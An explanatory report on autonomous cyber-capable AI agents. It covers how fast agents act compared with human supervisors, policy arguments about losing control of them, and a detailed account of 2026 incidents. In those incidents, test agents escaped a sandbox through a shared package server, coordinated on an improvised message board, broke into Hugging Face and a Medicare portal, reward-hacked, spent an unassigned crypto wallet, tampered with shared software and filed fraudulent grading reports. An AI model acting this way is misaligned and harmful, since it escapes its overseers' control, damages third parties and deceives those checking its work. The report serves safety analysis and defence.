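Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second during the campaign. It soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

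ExploitGym reports how long each task took and how many times the agent called its model. GPT-5.5 averaged 375 calls in 70 minutes per task, or one every 11 seconds. Mythos Preview averaged 289 calls in 102 minutes, or one every 21 seconds. A person who needs 30 seconds to understand each call could review 120 an hour, while GPT-5.5 would make about 320 and Mythos Preview about 170.

At that pace, two people could properly follow one Mythos Preview agent. But few organisations would pay two people to watch one agent, since such software appeals largely because one operator can run many copies. If thirty agents worked at Mythos Preview's pace, a single supervisor could read about one step in forty. A step can also do much more than is apparent, since one model call may start a program that contacts thousands of machines.

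The target's defenders, by contrast, first have to notice the intruder. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found that intruders in its 2024 cases went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. Anthropic, which could see everything the hackers typed into Claude, took about ten days to map the 2025 campaign and shut down the accounts. Human-led attacks were already faster than that in 2024, according to CrowdStrike figures cited by Wei and colleagues on how long criminal intruders took to move beyond the first machine they entered.

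| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 made one model call in ExploitGym | 11 seconds on average |
| Mythos Preview made one model call in ExploitGym | 21 seconds on average |
| Criminal intruders moved beyond their first machine, 2024 | 48 minutes on average, 51 seconds at the fastest |
| Mythos Preview completed a successful ExploitGym task | 55 minutes on average |
| GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy | 15.4 hours (median), 5 hours 18 minutes at the fastest |
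| Anthropic investigated the 2025 campaign | About 10 days |
| Intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's 2024 cases | 11 days (median) |

The speed claim is well supported for defenders who take days to notice an intruder, but weaker for a security team that is already watching. The best model still needed hours to take over a well-protected network, and given its mediocre record on evasion, it might well set off an alarm in that time. Someone would then have to read the alarm and act on it promptly, which is far from certain on a weekend night.

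Operators can read every step a single agent takes, but this becomes impractical when they run thirty. They can still choose the targets and approve the larger steps, as the hackers of 2025 apparently did. But they would usually rely on the agents' own descriptions of what they had found and planned to do next, and in 2025 some of those descriptions were wrong.

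## The argument that operators could lose control, and the replies, 2020 to 2026

Operators who rely on an agent's own account of its work may supervise it badly, but they can usually still turn it off. A small policy literature addresses whether they could also lose that ability. It began in 2020 with the more basic question of whether machine learning would matter much to hackers.

### Two reports from Georgetown

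*Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020), an early assessment for CSET, called machine learning overhyped but important. Ordinary automation already did most of what attackers wanted, and machine learning tools needed data and expertise that few attackers had. Buchanan and colleagues doubted that machine learning would do much to help malware spread indiscriminately. NotPetya had done billions of dollars of damage before most IT departments knew they were under attack, so a state that wanted to repeat it had little reason to build more sophisticated malware.

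Buchanan and colleagues made an exception for reinforcement learning, which they thought could transform hacking in the medium to long term. Experts had repeatedly underestimated it. Some had thought a computer was ten years from beating the best human Go players, and it took less than two. The researchers saw an advantage in programmers rewarding an outcome and leaving the agent free to find its own way there. Under the selection claim, that freedom is the danger. They discussed highly destructive attacks on industrial machinery, but as something an attacker would train an agent to do on purpose.

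One of their examples, the penetration-testing tool Deep Exploit, suggests the opposite. It used reinforcement learning to choose an attack that worked on the first try, so it did not have to launch many in quick succession.

They also pointed out that an attacker may need an accurate simulation of a particular network to train an agent for it, and that the data for that simulation may exist only inside the network. An attacker who already has enough access to collect that data may not need the agent.

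A second CSET report, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021), gave a reason why states might accept less control. It explored a worst case in which defenders depend on learning systems that work well but have flaws nobody can simply patch. To exploit such a flaw, a rival has to study or sabotage the defence early, and the attack may stop working when the defence learns something new. States would then have reasons to break into one another's networks sooner and, in a crisis, to use an attack before it stopped working.

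In a brief discussion of autonomy, Hoffman writes that malware that takes orders from an outside server risks detection, so an attacker may prefer malware that acts alone. Without human control, such malware might carry "greater risk of unintended impacts that spread beyond the target network". The operator would have given up some control deliberately to avoid detection, rather than losing it through a malfunction.

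### Military agents that nobody can remove

By June 2025 the question had changed from whether learning would help attackers to whether they could call their agents back. Dubber and Lazar complained that AI safety researchers described loss of control too vaguely, usually with a superintelligence as the culprit, while military ethicists concentrated on armed robots. Their own argument needs neither. It has four premises:

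1. Fully autonomous cyber agents are feasible, or soon will be.
2. States have reasons to field them early.
3. States will aim them at critical infrastructure.
4. Agents that copy themselves will be very hard to remove.

To support the first premise, they went through the stages of a cyberattack and cited an AI tool that could handle each one except the last, deciding what to do inside the target. AI was still weakest at that stage, and they admitted that a reliable planner was possible but did not yet exist. The hacking results of 2026 have made this premise much easier to accept.

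The second premise rests partly on coercion, since a state that can threaten another's electricity or water has a bargaining tool. It also rests on the "cyber dead hand", a term that comes from Cold War ideas for automatic nuclear retaliation. Such an agent would strike back by itself if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. Smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons might find this especially attractive. Rivalry would then push states to field agents before fully testing them.

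A dead hand is also the clearest case of weak control by design. It deters an enemy only if it can act when nobody can give it orders. But if an enemy cut the operators' connection to it, they would be unable to call it off.

Dubber and Lazar conclude that these agents pose a catastrophic risk, by which they mean an event of "low or unknown probability" with enormous losses. Under that definition they do not have to show that the event is likely, and they give no estimate. They say little about why an agent would stop obeying, mentioning only a failed deployment, an escape from a laboratory, and the possibility that an agent's planning might lead it to copy itself as a useful step. Most of their argument is about how hard it would be to recover afterwards.

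### The 2026 report and its three routes

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is a longer and more cautious treatment. It concerns agents that could run a whole campaign without supervision, at the level of about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. *When AI Runs the Operations*, the same authors' summary in Just Security, sets a higher minimum of roughly tens of hackers and at least $1 million.

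IAPS partly fills the gap that Dubber and Lazar left. It describes three ways operators could lose control of an agent. The first is misalignment, in which the agent departs from what its operator intended. In the report's example, an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. Second, an adversary could take over the command channel and turn the agent against its owner. Third, several agents could each work as designed but together cause a disaster, much as automated trading did in the "flash crash" of 2010.

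In the hospital example, the operators might still have a working off switch, so whether they lost control depends on the definition. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* uses the term for cases where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. That could include the hospital example even if the operators stopped the agent as soon as they noticed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found existing definitions so varied that it proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. IAPS broadly follows this scheme and reserves "loss of control" for significant damage that is much harder to contain. Under its usage, an incident with considerable collateral damage could still be classed as a deviation.

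### A forecast of 2028 to 2030

IAPS estimated when such agents might become feasible by extrapolating from task length, measured in human working time as in AISI's tests. It set the target at one month of work, which it counted as about 192 hours, with a 50% chance of success. If the task length is now $H_0$ and doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a target H is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{H}{H_0}$$

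The report used figures from METR, a group that measures AI abilities, for software engineering and figures from AISI for hacking. The first two rows below are the report's own estimates, and the other two apply the same formula to different inputs.

| Tasks and success rate | Starting length | Doubling time | Doublings needed | One-month tasks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
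| Hacking, 50% | 1 hour 20 minutes (mid-2025) | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
| Software, 80% | 55 minutes (December 2025) | 7 months | 7.7 | Mid-2030 |
| Hacking, 50%, at AISI's later rate | 1 hour 20 minutes (mid-2025) | 4.7 months | 7.2 | Spring 2028 |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the software estimate by about twenty months. Using AISI's newer doubling time brings the hacking estimate forward by about two years, if that rate also holds at 50% success. The range of 2028 to 2030 is therefore more precise than the method can support, and IAPS itself calls the figures a suggestive sketch. It also points out that a campaign may need more than a month of work. A six-month target would delay its estimates to between 2030 and early 2032.

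The larger uncertainty is about what the tasks measure. The agents in the report would need to be able to break into networks and to keep themselves running by finding computing power, coordinating copies and avoiding shutdown. They would become feasible only when all of these skills were good enough. Break-in skills have improved faster than the report's trend, but even GPT-6.2 Astra didn't have to find or pay for the computers it ran on when it broke into Zero Energy.

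### Why early agents would probably fail to stay free

IAPS considers lasting loss of control unlikely with early agents. An agent that escaped would have to cover its own running costs, keep pursuing the same aims as it adapted, and resist its developer's attempts to reprogram it or shut it down. Many would fail before doing much harm. Others might survive as what IAPS calls the "roaches of the internet", their numbers held down by constant pressure from the authorities, as happens with human cybercriminals.

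That balance could change if agents learned to improve themselves cheaply after release, or if a corrupt or hostile government sheltered them in return for money or intelligence. The report describes the second scenario as highly speculative, since the agent would need diplomatic skills well beyond hacking and would have to find people willing to trust it. The case for preparing anyway is that agents might become able to sustain themselves with little warning, and might become hard to stop soon after.

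In their summary for Just Security, the authors add that the ability to resist being switched off follows in some ways from what makes these agents effective. This is convincing as a claim about ability, because an agent that can survive a defender's efforts to remove it could also survive its operator's if the operator had lost the connection to it. But it doesn't show that the agent would try to resist an operator who still had the connection. That would take some fault in its goals or training, and the agent's effectiveness is not evidence of such a fault.

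### Brittleness

Critics of the first premise say that autonomous agents are too brittle to work without people. They argue that agents fail in unfamiliar situations and that an enemy can feed them misleading information, so an agent would stall or mistake harmless traffic for a target.

Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because traffic follows published rules and comes with labels. They point out that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage without adapting to anything. They concede that they cannot entirely dismiss the objection.

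Brittleness is a reason to doubt that an agent would survive for months, but not that it would cause damage. A brittle agent could break something that many organisations share and then get stuck, much as WannaCry caused damage despite having a kill switch. Brittleness also makes an agent slightly more likely to harm bystanders in its first hour, because it can cause collateral damage by mistaking harmless traffic for a target.

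Andrew Patel, a researcher at the security firm F-Secure, raised a related objection specific to reinforcement learning in an undated column for SC Media. He argued that an attack tool trained this way would be only as good as its training scenarios and could not discover new attacks. He added that training might take weeks or months, so writing the logic by hand could be more practical. His objection fit the agents in simulated networks fairly well, but it no longer holds for language models, which begin reinforcement learning with knowledge from earlier training.

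Patel's other point was that an agent that learns to reach its goal in the fewest steps may set off alarms along the way, and this has held up better. GPT-6 Astra's weak progress on evasion is consistent with it. If fast agents keep setting off alarms, defenders have a better chance of catching them, though in a fast outbreak the alarm may come after the harm.

Hoffman adds that brittleness can persist in systems that learn from opponents. Agents trained against one adaptive adversary often overfit to it, so what helps them against that adversary leaves them vulnerable to a new one. Defenders could exploit this weakness in a rogue agent, but a rival state could also use it to redirect an agent that its operators believed they controlled.

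### Size and running costs

Unlike a small worm, a capable model needs expensive chips and a lot of storage. IAPS estimated that the first suitable agents would need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100s, a type of high-end AI chip. Few machines could host a full copy, so the premise about copying is much weaker for these agents than for ordinary malware.

Dubber and Lazar answered that defenders often overlook large movements of data. They cited breaches at the insurer Anthem and at AT&T, among others, in which intruders took hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. They also suggested that an agent might spread itself over many machines. They admitted that delays and limited bandwidth would slow it down, but expected engineers to overcome this within a few years.

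The breaches are imperfect evidence because a thief can move data once and leave, whereas a running model uses chips and electricity every day, and somebody receives the bill. An unexplained bill is one of the oldest signs of an intruder. Buchanan and colleagues recount that in 1986 a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts of a Californian laboratory led to the discovery of a hacker working for the KGB.

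However, the computing needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of two to three each year, according to figures that the IAPS report cites. At a factor of 2.5, an agent that needs 100 chips today would need 16 in two years and about three in four years. The report also cites a test in which earlier agents could set up rented computers but failed every identity check a provider might impose.

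The cost objection therefore holds for now if an agent has to pay for its own computers, but it will probably weaken. It has little force when a government pays for them. Cost also doesn't limit what an agent can do to other people's systems before someone cuts off its resources.

### What states want from a cyberattack

The third premise, that states would aim these agents at critical infrastructure, is too strong. IAPS cites a dataset of publicly attributed state operations in which about 60% were espionage, 28% were disruption and 11% did more serious damage. Spies want to remain unnoticed, and a destructive attack reveals the access that made it possible. Attackers also usually have to tailor a destructive attack to one target.

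Physical destruction is harder still, because many plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override. Attackers who compromised the safety controls of a Saudi petrochemical plant, apparently hoping to cause an explosion, twice triggered a safe shutdown instead, which revealed the intrusion. Russia's missiles and drones did far more damage in Ukraine than its hackers did.

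The reply is that agents would change some of these constraints. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, whose work Just Security cites, found that Russian cyber operations became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as initial resources ran out. Software that does the work of skilled operators would ease the shortage, but it would not remove the pressure relief valves.

Commanders also have professional reasons to dislike independent agents. In his August 2026 essay *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cites the military analyst Jack Watling's argument that command consists largely of restricting autonomy, because impulsive decisions by individuals can ruin a mission. Martin wants the owner of an agent to answer for whatever it does, as a commander answers for subordinates.

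States want to control agents closely for the sake of precision, but they also want deniability, and investigators might trace any contact between an operator and an agent. IAPS expects this to push operators to give agents more autonomy even in operations they mean to direct, which is the same trade-off Hoffman describes. States also distance themselves by using contractors and proxies, which often have weaker oversight. Official policy is moving in the same direction. In its cyber strategy of 6 March 2026, the US promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defence and disruption, although it also says this should happen securely.

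Restraint is therefore a good reason to doubt that a careful major power would release a destructive agent and let it run, but a weaker one when a proxy operates the agent or a government fears for its survival.

IAPS treats accidental nuclear escalation as a tail risk, alongside lasting loss of control. Some satellites and networks carry both conventional and nuclear communications, so an attack meant for the former could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves little time to work out what the attacker intended. Even a careful attack by an agent that doesn't resist shutdown could cause escalation if it hit a shared component and the operator found out too late.

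### Harm to the attacker

An attacker who destroys widely used code is likely to depend on it too. NotPetya, for example, infected the Russian oil company Rosneft. This dependence gives states a selfish reason to avoid such attacks. It is probably the best objection to the idea that states would deliberately release an agent that disables shared software.

The objection has gaps even when humans make the decisions. Fear of damaging their own side restrains only people who know what depends on the component, and it restrains them less if their country is poorly connected. It also did not prevent NotPetya. IAPS adds that a rogue agent might not share a state's fear of retaliation or of damaging its own side.

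Training creates another gap, between the operator's interests and the agent's reward. In the earlier worked example, disabling the shared component had an expected reward of 9, compared with 6 for the targeted method. Suppose 4 of the 50 units of harm fall on the operator's own country, and the operator counts each as a loss of one point. Disabling the shared component is then worth 5 to the operator, who should prefer the targeted method. If the training score leaves out those 4 units, the agent's expected rewards are still 9 and 6, which favors disabling the shared component. The operator's self-interest limits the harm only if someone builds it into the score or checks the agent's choice.

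### Which arguments need reinforcement learning

Most of the published argument would hold for any sufficiently capable autonomous agent. How an agent acquired its skills does not change the reasons states might field it, the difficulty of removing its copies, the cost of running it or the risk of nuclear misunderstanding. A developer could instruct an agent to copy itself, or a language model could work out that step from a general goal.

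Reinforcement learning matters most to the misalignment route, where it could explain how an agent adopts a harmful method that nobody chose and why the attacker's own interests might fail to restrain it. IAPS cites research showing that AI systems sometimes pursue a measurable substitute for the real goal, and that some have deceived people or resisted shutdown in experiments. Neither IAPS nor Dubber and Lazar present an experiment in which training on reward led a hacking agent to prefer a destructive method over a careful one. Their arguments give reason to expect worse consequences if an agent had such a preference, but don't show that the preference is more likely to arise.

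Both sides cite the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test reached outside systems. Martin considers the tests highly artificial and the real-world harm negligible, "arguably" zero. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the same incidents to a list of warning signs for loss of control, including a model continuing after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

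## Incidents of 2026 in which agents reached systems outside their task

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 break-in tasks. Nobody had asked them to attack anything outside the benchmark. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident traces their behaviour to training runs in the spring.

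A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and work with other agents. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### Notes on a shared server

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package server, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many agents shared the same credentials for it.

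On 8 May, an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored on Google Drive. The agent couldn't reach them, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another run, which was missing a protein database, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the server as a message board although they were supposed to work alone.

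On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time. But the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or see why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff correctly traced the activity to the test. They saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the activity continued for another week.

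This was a case of human-on-the-loop oversight, and it failed only at the last step. People noticed the problem within about a day and could have intervened but decided not to, so the agents' speed had little to do with the failure.

### The outage and the repair

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it became unavailable. While restoring it the next day, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Replacing the server also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

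The replacement came online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times for this incident are UTC). Agents reached the internet through it 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents, unlike the Slammer worm, could look for others.

### Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

Agents stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might host material about the test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on a public page and shared them on the board. Agents extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 16:07 they were running commands on a company server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

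By the end, agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent changed a private repository and proposed merging the change, which never reached a release.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company's later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that someone may have had the access to change a package even if no unauthorised package went out. The agents evidently could change some internal systems,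 so the damage was limited partly because of what they were looking for.

The agents launched the attack from a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

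Agents also compromised systems on OpenAI's own network, taking control of the rebuilt package server on 13 July and gaining administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### How long it took to notice

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The last recorded action on its systems was at 14:14 on 13 July. The attack happened largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

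On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July about suspicious activity inside the company's network. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and exchanged information with Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

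| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through the package server, 26 May | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 54 days |
| Alert about the package server, 27 June | OpenAI takes the server offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Agents run their first command at Hugging Face, 11 July | Last recorded action there, 13 July | 46 hours |
| Agents run their first command at Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Nearly 8 days |
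| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, the same day | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 2 days |

Containment took longer than the table shows. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

The delay of five and a half hours is the best evidence for the claim that agents can outrun human monitoring. Staff reacted quickly, by ordinary standards, to a puzzling alert on a Sunday, but in that time agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of the cluster. The longer delays are weaker evidence, because somebody at OpenAI knew at least part of what was happening for much of the 54 days.

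Hugging Face recovered a log of about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took 7,677 of these actions on 11 July alone, or one every 11 seconds. A person spending thirty seconds on each action would have needed about 147 hours to read the whole log.

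Hugging Face had AI agents read the log instead, and they finished in hours. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused much of the work because a log full of attack commands looks like an attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it could run itself. So defenders could analyse an attack at roughly the attackers' pace, provided they had a model that wouldn't refuse the work.

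### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI identifies four behaviours by the models that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals.

Through reward hacking, agents tried to pass the test without solving its tasks, and the impossible tasks gave them a reason to try. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might have no solution. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside the group. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

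Most of the agents had obtained the correct secret string by cheating. But they had read online about ExploitGym's rule on using the assigned flaw, and they expected a grader to check their method and disqualify them. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the string to try to get past that check.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so none of this raised the agents' scores. The episode also suggests that grading how an agent wins may not keep it within its scope. The check the agents expected covered how they obtained the string but not what they did to Hugging Face along the way, and believing in it gave them a reason to go further out of scope.

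Agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it had received permission. Others refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and left. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of METR and the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was out of scope.

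### What the models brought from training

ExploitGym was used to test the model, not to train it, so nothing the agents did to Hugging Face could earn a reward that changed the model. If reinforcement learning produced the behaviour, it did so during earlier training. OpenAI searched its training records for the behaviour.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gained administrator control of the machine and changed it. OpenAI says cases like this also earned a reward.

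OpenAI also used AI monitors to search millions of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their infrastructure. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began with legitimate training in teamwork, which agents then applied to tasks they were supposed to do alone. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and the unintended internet access.

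Impossible tasks may be especially harmful in training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task that has no honest solution, and one attempt cheats without being caught. The group method described earlier subtracts the average reward, 0.125, from each attempt's reward, so the cheating attempt gets +0.875 and each honest failure gets −0.125. The model can only learn to cheat from that task. OpenAI's report doesn't specify its training method, but any method that rewards success would have a similar problem.

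*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who believes "successful cheating was actually rewarded" in training. OpenAI's examples support his view. It is less clear how much such rewards explain the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained without the faulty rewards and says only that reinforcement "may have contributed". The monitoring also benefited from hindsight, because OpenAI had made the monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in July.

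### A test score and no opponent

The agents in this case were trying to get a passing score and treated Hugging Face as an obstacle to it. The incident is good evidence that training can reward agents for entering systems their designers did not want them to enter. It is poor evidence that training favours destructive methods of beating an opponent, because the agents were not trying to defeat anyone.

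Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent destructive commands to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. The package server's failure on 4 July was more like the congestion caused by the Slammer worm. Agents were using the server heavily for their own purposes, and it stopped working. Nobody has shown that any of them meant to disable it.

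A less noticed event on 9 July comes closer to the concern about damage beyond the target. An agent replaced a trusted piece of test software in the package server's store with a version it controlled, so that its assigned target would run the altered version and be easy to break into. The store was shared, so other tests that requested the same software could have received the altered version too. OpenAI found no sign that any did.

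That agent tampered with a shared component to beat its own target, and the possible effect on others did not stop it. In this case, the others sharing the component were more of OpenAI's own tests. On a server used by unrelated companies, the same method could have reached all of them. This was only one attempt, though, and the agent altered the component without disabling it.

The measured harm to outsiders was small, but Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, so Martin's estimate of "arguably" zero is too low. The potential for wider harm was larger, because for a time agents were using an improvised message board to share ways to break into a commercial product, JFrog's Artifactory. Willison (2026) noted that the product's release notes credited OpenAI with eight separate flaws. JFrog has since released fixes, though the agents had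 not been looking for flaws in order to protect its customers.

### Misaligned training or poor containment

OpenAI's account supports two readings of the incident, and people tend to prefer one of them.

The first explanation is that OpenAI trained models that cheat, and that this led to the rest. The training examples support this, as does the participation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it harder to blame one unusual prototype. The agents' reasoning also shows that many understood they were exceeding their instructions, so better instructions alone might not have stopped them.

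The models behaved roughly as one should expect of capable hacking agents in a poorly isolated test environment. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. Dubach thinks explanations that blame only the model are weak, because so much security and other software surrounds it.

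A hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. If one agent in ten would otherwise attack outside systems, one in a thousand still would after the reduction, and a company running 5,000 agents could expect five to do so. In July, a single agent started the new message board.

OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is probably true, though OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June somebody received one and let the test continue.

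Poor containment is the better documented explanation. It rests on failures with known dates: a shared server with a route to the internet, an early warning that never reached the right people, and a decision to carry on. On 21 July, OpenAI still described the test environment as "highly isolated", although agents had first got out of its research environment eight weeks earlier. The other explanation, misaligned training, rests on OpenAI's own interpretation of records that few outsiders have seen. But better containment would not have stopped the models from trying to get out, and anyone who deployed them elsewhere would also have had to contain them.

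Schneier compared the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped, and asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI. The comparison works well for containment but less well for the cause, because Morris's worm had a single bug, whereas OpenAI found several things that may have contributed to the incident.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, a week before agents took over the package server, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and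 non-public data.

OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that the agent had read some of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The prime minister also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised.

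This time the delays were longer. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

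The Medicare case is smaller than the Hugging Face case but in one way more troubling, because its agent had a research task. One can argue that the Hugging Face agents, which had a hacking task, merely applied it too broadly. The Medicare case also suggests a limit to containment, because an agent that needs the web for legitimate research can reach other people's websites without having to break out.

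### OpenAI's other cases

In September OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October its public list had grown to 19 cases. Most dated from May and June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public.

In one case, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. The automated grader did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. If a grader like that is used in training, it will sometimes reward models for bypassing access controls.

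In another case, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have taken them. OpenAI discovered this in September. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model acting as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

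We can't calculate the rate of such incidents from OpenAI's list of nineteen cases among billions of runs, because the list includes only what OpenAI looked for, recognised and chose to publish. The cluster in May and June may reflect the models it was training at the time, or where its reviewers searched hardest.

Outside testers have seen related behaviour. Irregular found agents overstepping their instructions in experiments with routine tasks, much as the Medicare agent did. The UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent tried to alter a public open-source project. That attempt bears more directly on the concern about shared code than most of OpenAI's cases do, because a change to such a project can reach everyone who installs it.

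## Technical defences and limits on the agents themselves

An agent's developer can try to stop it from tampering with shared software by setting its reward, restricting its actions and shutting it down. Organisations that install the software, such as hospitals and utilities, have no such control over the agent. They can only prepare for a successful attack by limiting how far the damage would spread and how long it would last.

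### Putting a price on side effects

A side-effect penalty addresses the selection claim. It lowers the score of a method that does needless damage, so training has less reason to favour it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide such penalties into a baseline state and a measure of deviation from it. In general form, the reward at each step becomes

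$$r'_t=r_t-\lambda\,d(s_t,b_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $s_t$ is the current state, $b_t$ is the baseline, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts.

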